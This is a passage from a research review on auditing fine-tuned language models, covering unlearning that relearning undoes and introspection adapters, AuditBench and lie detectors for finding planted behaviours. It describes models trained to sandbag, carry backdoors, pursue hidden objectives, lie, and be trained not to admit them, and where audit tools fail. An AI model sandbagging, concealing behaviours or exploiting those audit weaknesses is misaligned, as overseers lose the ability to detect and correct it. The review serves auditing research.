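The score's correlation with recovery depended on the recovery method. When the researchers put examples in the prompt, models with more scattered activations recovered less knowledge, with a correlation of −0.51. They expected this direction, but the differences were very small because such prompts recovered almost nothing from any model. For steering and for adversarial strings added to the prompt, related measures of scatter correlated with more recovery, at 0.48 and 0.45. The researchers suggest that scattered activations might give these attacks more directions to exploit. They did not test retraining, so it is unknown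 whether the measure predicts relearning.

### When a ruined model looks thoroughly unlearned

A model can also fail every test of stored knowledge because unlearning has broken it. Gradient ascent on Pythia-70M suppressed recall far more than any other method Rupa and Andy tried, but it also raised the model's perplexity on other text from 191 to over 10,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this model could hardly predict anything.

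The relearning test doesn't catch this error and can make it worse. In the TRIAGE experiment, the model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget set, while three collapsed models, including the one unlearned with gradient ascent, regained at most 1.2 points. Someone who looked only at relearning would judge the collapsed models the most secure.

Testing a model on text unrelated to the forgotten subject distinguishes missing knowledge from general damage. The collapsed models had CoFi shifts of 11% to 15% on general text, compared with 0.24% for RMU. In Xu and colleagues' Yi-6B model that never recovered, the PCA distance was 133 on the forget set and 121 on the retain set, so the damage extended well beyond the forgotten subject. The fragmentation score can't make this distinction alone, since a broken model might scatter its activations as a model without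 the knowledge would. Peleg and colleagues therefore also checked whether each model kept at least 80% of its original performance on the retain set.

Some output scores mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that knowledge has returned when it has not. Xu and colleagues used a membership-inference test, which judges from token probabilities whether a text was in the training data. On the collapsed Yi-6B model, the test's score fell from 70.8 to 26.1 after unlearning and rose to 74.5 after retraining, but the model's accuracy on the forget set was still only 2.1%.

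The most convincing sign of removal would be a model that works normally on everything else, regains its retain-set accuracy under retraining, and still doesn't recover the forgotten knowledge. Xu and colleagues came closest with WAGLE, a method that restricts gradient ascent to the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy in Yi-6B fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Unlearning also lowered retain-set accuracy, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The test was easy to pass because they retrained on none of the forget set, whereas in their main experiments as little as 10% of it was enough to restore performance.

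### The base model and the never-trained model

An auditor needs the base model to know how much knowledge there was to lose. Without the base model's figure of 78.9%, the auditor couldn't tell whether 27.8% was a large drop. Computing PCA distance, CKA and CoFi also requires the base model.

Peleg and colleagues compared their scores with Xu and colleagues' measures on the same unlearned models, and neither set was clearly better. Fragmentation had a stronger absolute correlation with recovery from examples in the prompt, at 0.57 against 0.38. CKA had a slightly stronger one with recovery from adversarial strings, at 0.37 against 0.32.

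The bigger difficulty is that the base model has the knowledge, so distance from it shows change and not removal. The never-trained model shows what removal would look like. With both, an auditor can see where the unlearned model falls between them:

share of the gap that remains = (s_unlearned − s_never) / (s_base − s_never)

In Rupa and Andy's copying experiment, the probe scored 1.000 on the base model at layer 3, 0.922 on the unlearned copy and 0.589 on the clean model. About 81% of the gap between the base and clean models remained, which shows that the unlearned copy was much closer to the model that had memorized the secrets. This doesn't mean that 81% of the knowledge remained, because probe accuracy doesn't measure how much a model knows.

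When fine-tuning added the facts, a control model that was never trained on them may already exist. For example, if a developer fine-tuned a chat model on company records and later unlearned them, the chat model from before that fine-tuning is a suitable control. An auditor who can obtain only one earlier checkpoint would often learn more from this one than from the model just before unlearning. For knowledge from pretraining, creating a control usually means repeating pretraining on filtered data, which few auditors can afford.

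### Has any method passed both tests?

A high score on output tests doesn't predict whether unlearning will resist retraining. *BLADE* (2026) got the best overall score in its own comparison on a TOFU task, 0.970 out of 1, but relearning still weakened its unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that ordinary unlearning methods mainly change activations along their dominant directions, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes along minor directions survived retraining better.

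Several newer methods resist retraining for a while. After 50 steps of retraining, PRISM, from *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), still scored zero for remaining knowledge, while RMU scored 48.7. PRISM's score rose to 24.4 after 100 steps. A method in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) kept accuracy below 40% through five rounds of retraining, while most other methods reached about 50%. Guessing gives 35%. Neither test included a control model that was never trained on the removed knowledge. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a control on TOFU. Models unlearned with its method, DareU, relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training, but did not match the control.

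Rupa and Andy found one edit that removed both recall and the probe's signal in their small transformer. When they set the input vectors of the secret's tokens to zero, the probe's score fell to exactly 50%. This edit is crude, because it also stops the model from using those tokens for anything else. In their relearning test, an edit to the input vectors lasted only two steps. They also tried a version of their own method that uses activations averaged over all tokens instead of the last token alone. It brought a linear probe close to chance at middle layers of Pythia, but a non-linear classifier still scored 0.789 there, and the signal returned at the last layer. This version also further reduced the model's general ability.

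The best relearning result belongs to Lee and colleagues. Because their randomly initialized model had copied the control's outputs without inheriting a head start, they tried the same with ordinary unlearning: suppress the knowledge first, then train a new model to copy the suppressed one. This made relearning much slower. To save computation, their method UNDO only partly erases the old weights:

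θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0, which keeps the unlearned weights, to 1, which discards them. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen the forgotten data, for 60% to 80% of the cost of training one from scratch.

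None of these methods has been shown to pass both tests. UNDO is the most promising, because it damages the weights where the other methods leave traces. Researchers could check it by running a held-out memorization probe on UNDO models at several values of α, and on the base model and the never-trained control for comparison.

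## Asking the fine-tuned model what it learned

An auditor can also ask the fine-tuned model what its training changed. The answer can state a whole claim or behaviour in a sentence, while comparisons of activations or token scores usually produce a list of words. But a fluent answer may be false, so the auditor needs a way to tell accurate answers from invented ones.

### Plain questions

Models can sometimes describe tendencies not named in any training example, such as a taste for risk or a habit of writing insecure code. Bozoukov and colleagues asked a model trained on risky choices several questions, including how it would rate its taste for risk from 0 to 100, and its answers always matched its training. But the direction in the model's activations that produces these answers has almost nothing in common with the direction for insecure code, so a model that accurately describes one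 learned tendency may fail to describe another.

These short answers are weak evidence that the model knows something about itself. Training that makes the model choose risky options may also make the word "risk" a more likely answer to almost any question about its preferences. An auditor could still use the answers, but shouldn't assume the model can also report facts that take a full sentence to state.

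The length of training can also affect whether a model can describe what it learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. With sustained fine-tuning, the models could come to describe those preferences accurately without any training in self-report. Over the same period, the model's representation of the preferences moved to earlier layers. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if its representation appears early enough for later layers to put it into words. If so, a model could act on something it has learned long before it could report it.

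Self-reports are more informative when they can be compared before and after fine-tuning. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause broadly harmful behaviour, and then on data known to reverse it. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the base model and the repaired versions did. An auditor could use these ratings to detect that something had changed, but not to find out what the model had learned.

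A fine-tuned model's answers about what it learned can be very misleading unless they are compared with the base model's. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 22 yes-or-no questions to the Llama 3.3 70B model that had learned 52 false claims about reward models and learned to exploit the biases they describe. The true answer for the fine-tuned model was yes to 11 of the questions, such as whether it was trained to exploit these biases. It answered yes to three of the 11. The base model, which had no such training, answered yes to four, including two of the same three. The fine-tuned model answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective, but no when asked whether it had a secret one.

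The original Llama model's answers also included claims to four other traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. For two newer Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%. The reliability of asking plain questions therefore depends heavily on the base model.

An auditor could use a lie detector to look for false denials. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that read activations or token probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the truth.

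Training a model to describe itself can make its descriptions more accurate, but it can also change the behavior it is meant to describe. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that tuned models became much better at predicting their own tendency to agree. But the tuning also shifted that tendency, most of all in a Llama model, whose predictions partly matched its behavior before the tuning.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

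*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), a method that avoids training on the model under study. The researchers make many fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with known content. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it describe its own change when asked. To study a new fine-tuned model, they add the same adapter and ask the same question.

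For n training models M(i), a question q and correct descriptions y(i), the adapter A minimizes

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log P(y(i) | q; M(i) + A), summing over the n models

In one layer, with input x, the combined model computes

W₀x + ΔW(i)x + BAx

where W₀ is the base model's weight matrix, ΔW(i) is the change from fine-tuning, and BA is the shared adapter's update. The question, W₀ and BA are the same for every training model, and only ΔW(i) differs. The adapter can therefore get all the descriptions right only if it makes the answer depend on ΔW(i). In effect, the base model and the adapter together form an interpreter that takes the weight difference as its input and gives a description as its output.

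The interpreter can use only the effects that the weight difference has while the model processes the question and writes its answer. It doesn't receive the difference as a list of numbers, and it has no separate copy of the base model's activations for comparison. Goel and colleagues warn that the added adapter could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

Other researchers read the weights directly. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, trained a separate network to predict an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights, without running the language model. They first had to put each update into a standard form, because infinitely many pairs of B and A give the same product. Their network does not write descriptions, and converting weights into words is harder. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) applied a form of logit lens to the main directions of three adapters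 trained for ALFWorld, a text-based game. In every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first somewhere, so a high rank could not show what any one adapter had learned.

### Hidden topics and news stories

Goel and colleagues first tested DIT on hidden topics. They trained 4,760 small adapters. Each made a model refer to one topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100, asking "What topic were you trained on?" without the code.

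The second test comes closer to testing for stored facts. For each of 8,860 invented headlines, the researchers generated 100 news stories that left out the headline, and trained a model to write them. One headline was about a dragon boat race at a multicultural festival in Vancouver. The researchers then trained a second DIT adapter to state the headline and tested it on 100 new headlines.

The table gives average scores from 1 to 5 for two models with 4 billion parameters.

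| Adapter added | Hidden topics, Qwen / Gemma | News headlines, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 / 4.82 | 1.25 / 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 / 1.16 | 4.22 / 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 / 1.12 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on the kind of content it was trained on and hardly at all on the other kind. An auditor who expected a hidden topic and used the adapter trained for that would therefore have learned almost nothing about a model trained on news. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training sets and expect more varied data to help.

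The news facts were also easy to find with the right prompt, because training had taught the models to write the stories in response to "Please generate a short news story." Summarizing a story gave a less accurate headline than DIT, partly because the summary included extra details, but an auditor who read the story would still have learned about the event. The test shows that DIT can summarize stored facts, but not that it can find facts that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

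The topic adapter did generalize in other ways. It scored 4.66 when an invisible space character replaced the three-digit code. It also worked on models trained with larger LoRA adapters and, less reliably, on fully fine-tuned ones.

When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to name the code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right for any of five models. They suggest that naming the topic only requires activating the trained behaviour, while naming the code requires working backwards through whatever mechanism detects it. An auditor could therefore learn that a model sometimes talks about basketball without learning how to make it do so.

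### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues applied the same idea to larger models in *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026). They trained their introspection adapter with the same loss as DIT, but on more varied data, covering several categories of fine-tuned model and many differently worded questions.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |
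| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

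Models trained on narrow data can carry obvious traces of that data, and an adapter might learn to detect these traces instead of the behaviour. To reduce this risk, the researchers mixed ordinary chat into some datasets and, in others, included examples where a false trigger had no effect.

A second stage discourages invented reports. The researchers set aside 10% of the behaviours, collected the adapter's reports on those models, and had a judge score them from 1 to 10. They then formed pairs in which the better report scored at least 7 and at least two points more than the worse one. They also included correct descriptions as preferred reports and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the adapter on these pairs with the loss

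L = −log σ(β · [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log P(y) − log P_first(y)

Here y⁺ is the better report, y⁻ is the worse one, P_first is the probability from the adapter after the first stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better report gains probability relative to the worse one. This second stage improved accuracy, especially on models unlike those in training.

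But in every pair, the preferred and rejected answers both describe a behaviour, so the adapter gets little training in answering that nothing changed. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the base model, many of the behaviours it described came from the adapter's training set.

### What larger adapters found

Self-reports were more accurate in larger models. On new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

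More varied training helped mainly with behaviours similar to those in training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training on seven categories instead of one raised accuracy on such behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On a separate set of models trained to hide their behaviour, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. This second result is more relevant to an auditor unless the suspected behaviour closely resembles the training examples.

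Shenoy and colleagues also took the model with 52 planted biases and asked it 100 general questions about itself. It named 16 of the biases with the adapter and two without. These self-reports state the behaviour, while Diff Mining's tokens only hint at it. But the model never reported the goal behind these behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models. The adapter had been trained to report one behaviour per model, never a purpose that explained several.

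The results on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, are harder to interpret. The researchers tried the adapter on two sandbagging models from an earlier exercise in which ten detection methods had failed. These models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for misaligned models that did not sandbag. A sandbagging model is therefore only about twice as likely to make such a claim in any one response. An auditor who had put the chance of sandbagging at 10% would raise it to about 19% after one such response.

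The details of the claims were also mostly wrong. Many claims described passwords and subjects like those in the adapter's training data, for example that the model would fail questions about current events unless the user supplied a password. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter might have responded to some other similarity to the sandbagging models it was trained on. They had no harmless fine-tuned version of the Llama model as a control.

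In another test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. In 57.8% of runs, one of the five guesses in a summary of the adapter's reports was that the model would answer harmful requests, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. The cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models were not trained to predict. The function names in *Connecting the Dots* would be hard to recover for the same reason.

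The adapter worked less well on behaviours that the model already had when the adapter's training began. For two behaviours, reports were correct 22% and 26% of the time if fine-tuning added the behaviour later, but only 8% and 10% if the model had it from the start. Activation oracles have a similar weakness, so an auditor should train either tool on a version of the model from before the fine-tuning under study.

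Much simpler adapters keep part of the benefit. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding one fixed vector at one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as with no adapter. A rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved about 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already represent much of this information and that a small change is enough to make them report it.

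### AuditBench

The separate set of models in these experiments comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), a test of auditing tools. It has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, some favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others praise the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with 3,000 example conversations or with 40,000 synthetic documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour. One method trains on answers with the admissions removed. The other, called KTO, also penalizes the original admissions and hides the behaviour better.

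An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
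| Completing replies from supplied openings, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three methods did no better than chat alone. The agent often didn't try them. For example, it didn't use text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

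White-box tools such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method. On models trained with KTO, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

Models trained on documents were easier to audit. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker concealment, compared with 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. With raw text continuation, it succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Raw text continuation probably works because the prompts resemble the training documents, as in Contrastive Decoding Diffing. It is therefore a sensible first test for a suspected planted belief.

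Shenoy and colleagues used the same kind of agent to test their adapter. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. However, *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for raw text continuation, a black-box tool that needs no specially trained adapter, so the adapter's lead over the best black-box tool may be one point instead of six.

Neither ranking shows that self-report is better than comparing the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's. The white-box tools in *AuditBench* examine or steer the fine-tuned model alone. They do not include the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which subtracts the base model's activations.

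### When the adapter invents an answer

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour.

The adapter's success rate ranged from 100% for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies to zero for one that switched entirely to French. Changing only the LoRA settings used to train the French-phrases model reduced the adapter's success from near-perfect to almost none.

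When the adapter failed completely, it nearly always reported some other behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of its responses described an invented behaviour. On a model fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers, most of its wrong responses described invented behaviours. An auditor therefore can't rely on the adapter to report nothing when it can't identify what the model learned.

Kutsyk and Zieliński were testing a rival to their own method, SAR, which trains a new adapter for each model under study. They run the fine-tuned model on its own training prompts and on neutral prompts, and subtract the average activations:

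v = average h(training prompts) − average h(neutral prompts)

They then train the adapter to keep the model's activations close to the direction v while the model describes itself in English. This raised average success from 39% to 66% and reduced invented reports to 29% of responses, although human raters' labels suggest a smaller reduction. The auditor needs the fine-tuning data, so SAR mainly suits developers who have that data and want to know how a model has generalized from it.

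The reports seem to reflect more than the dataset. For the model that switched to French, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained SAR on checkpoints from different stages of fine-tuning, using the same data each time. The success rate stayed at or below 8% until the model had learned the behaviour, then rose above 50%.

In one test, a model trained to answer with former German city names had activations related to Germany even on neutral prompts. Subtracting these activations would have removed part of the signal, so the researchers subtracted the base model's activations on the neutral prompts instead.

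### Giving the adapter the difference separately

An ordinary introspection adapter has to find the effect of fine-tuning in activations that also contain the base model's own computation. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) introduced the delta-aware introspection adapter (DAIA), which separates the effect of fine-tuning from that computation. DAIA works on models fine-tuned with LoRA or similar methods, where the fine-tuning adds its own output to each layer.

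Let Δh be that added output. The two kinds of introspection adapter compute a layer's output as

ordinary: W₀x + Δh + BAx
DAIA: W₀x + B[A₁ · norm(W₀x) ; A₂ · norm(Δh)]

The semicolon joins the two results into one longer vector, and B, A₁ and A₂ are trained matrices. DAIA can therefore process what fine-tuning added separately from what the base model computes.

An ordinary adapter adds to the fine-tuned model's existing computation, but in DAIA, Δh affects the output only through the trained matrices. The system that answers is therefore closer to the base model with trained matrices that process Δh than to the fine-tuned model, so "self-report" is a loose description. The normalization also removes the overall size of each Δh, although results were worse without the normalization.

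Yoshida and colleagues trained and tested DAIA on 213 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They measured the side effects of fine-tuning rather than planting behaviours. They gave each fine-tuned model and its base model 1,523 safety-related prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and scored how far the replies complied with harmful requests. The adapter's task was to report whether the fine-tuned model had become safer or riskier in a category, and by how much.

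The table averages several scores over both base models and includes a probe trained on the same task.

| Test | Most common answer every time | Probe | Ordinary adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

DAIA did only slightly better than the ordinary adapter except when both the models and the categories were new, and the probe did better in one of the three tests. The averages also obscure a weak result for new Gemma models and new categories, where DAIA gave the right direction of change 51.9% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 51.0%.

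Separating the inputs did help in the hardest Qwen test. DAIA scored 32.5 on a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight, but only 17.5 when the researchers added the two inputs together and passed the sum to both branches. DAIA also wrote better free-form reports than the ordinary adapter in every test, while the probe could not write reports.

This test is more realistic than most tests of self-report, because the models came from the public and the researchers planted nothing in them. But it only measures changes in safety behaviour, so an adapter that correctly reports that a model gives riskier answers about malware might still fail to report a false belief about oven temperatures.

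### Choosing between self-report and internal comparison

For a single audit, comparing activations takes much less preparation than training an introspection adapter. ADL needs only the two models, some ordinary text and computation for steering. Training an adapter requires hundreds of fine-tuned models with known content, but auditors can then use it to question any number of new fine-tunes with little extra work. An adapter may therefore suit a company that hosts many versions of the same base model.

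The need for training examples also limits what the adapter can find. DIT's topic adapter could not describe news, and the introspection adapter described unfamiliar sandbagging in terms of passwords from its training. ADL has no such training set, so it can point to a subject nobody anticipated, but it can miss knowledge that barely affects ordinary text.

Both methods can mislead an auditor, but a false self-report may be more convincing because it describes an invented behaviour in a confidently worded sentence, whereas a list of loosely related tokens looks uncertain. Before relying on a report, an auditor should add the same adapter to the base model and to several harmless fine-tunes. If their reports describe the same behaviour, it probably comes from the adapter.

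The remaining reports are claims to test by giving both models ordinary prompts. Their detail makes this easier, since a report like "I praise Anthropic researchers uncritically" suggests an obvious experiment. But if the behaviour needs an unknown trigger, failing to observe it doesn't show that the report was false.

An auditor could also combine the two methods, since internal comparison might suggest a subject and an adapter could then answer questions about specific behaviours related to it. Shenoy and colleagues trained one version of the adapter to say whether the model had a named behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time. The auditor should include false suggestions about the same subject to check that the adapter doesn't simply agree with every suggestion.

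Researchers have tested self-report much less on facts than on behaviours. The news experiment is the clearest test on facts, and its models readily wrote about those facts when prompted. The document-trained *AuditBench* models also learned from statements of fact, but those statements described the models' own behaviour. By contrast, researchers have tested ADL on many planted claims about the world.

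A direct test would train an adapter on models with many different planted beliefs, mixing ordinary web text into the models' training data, and then test the adapter on beliefs it had never seen. The controls would be models trained on true documents about the same subjects. Shenoy and colleagues kept their full *AuditBench* performance with 40% of their training behaviours, or about 270 models. Synthetic documents for 270 beliefs would cost about $22,000 at the $80 per claim that Slocum and colleagues paid, not including training. If the adapter reported that a new model believes cakes bake at 450°F, but didn't report this for a control trained on 350°F, it would have recovered the claim as well as its subject.
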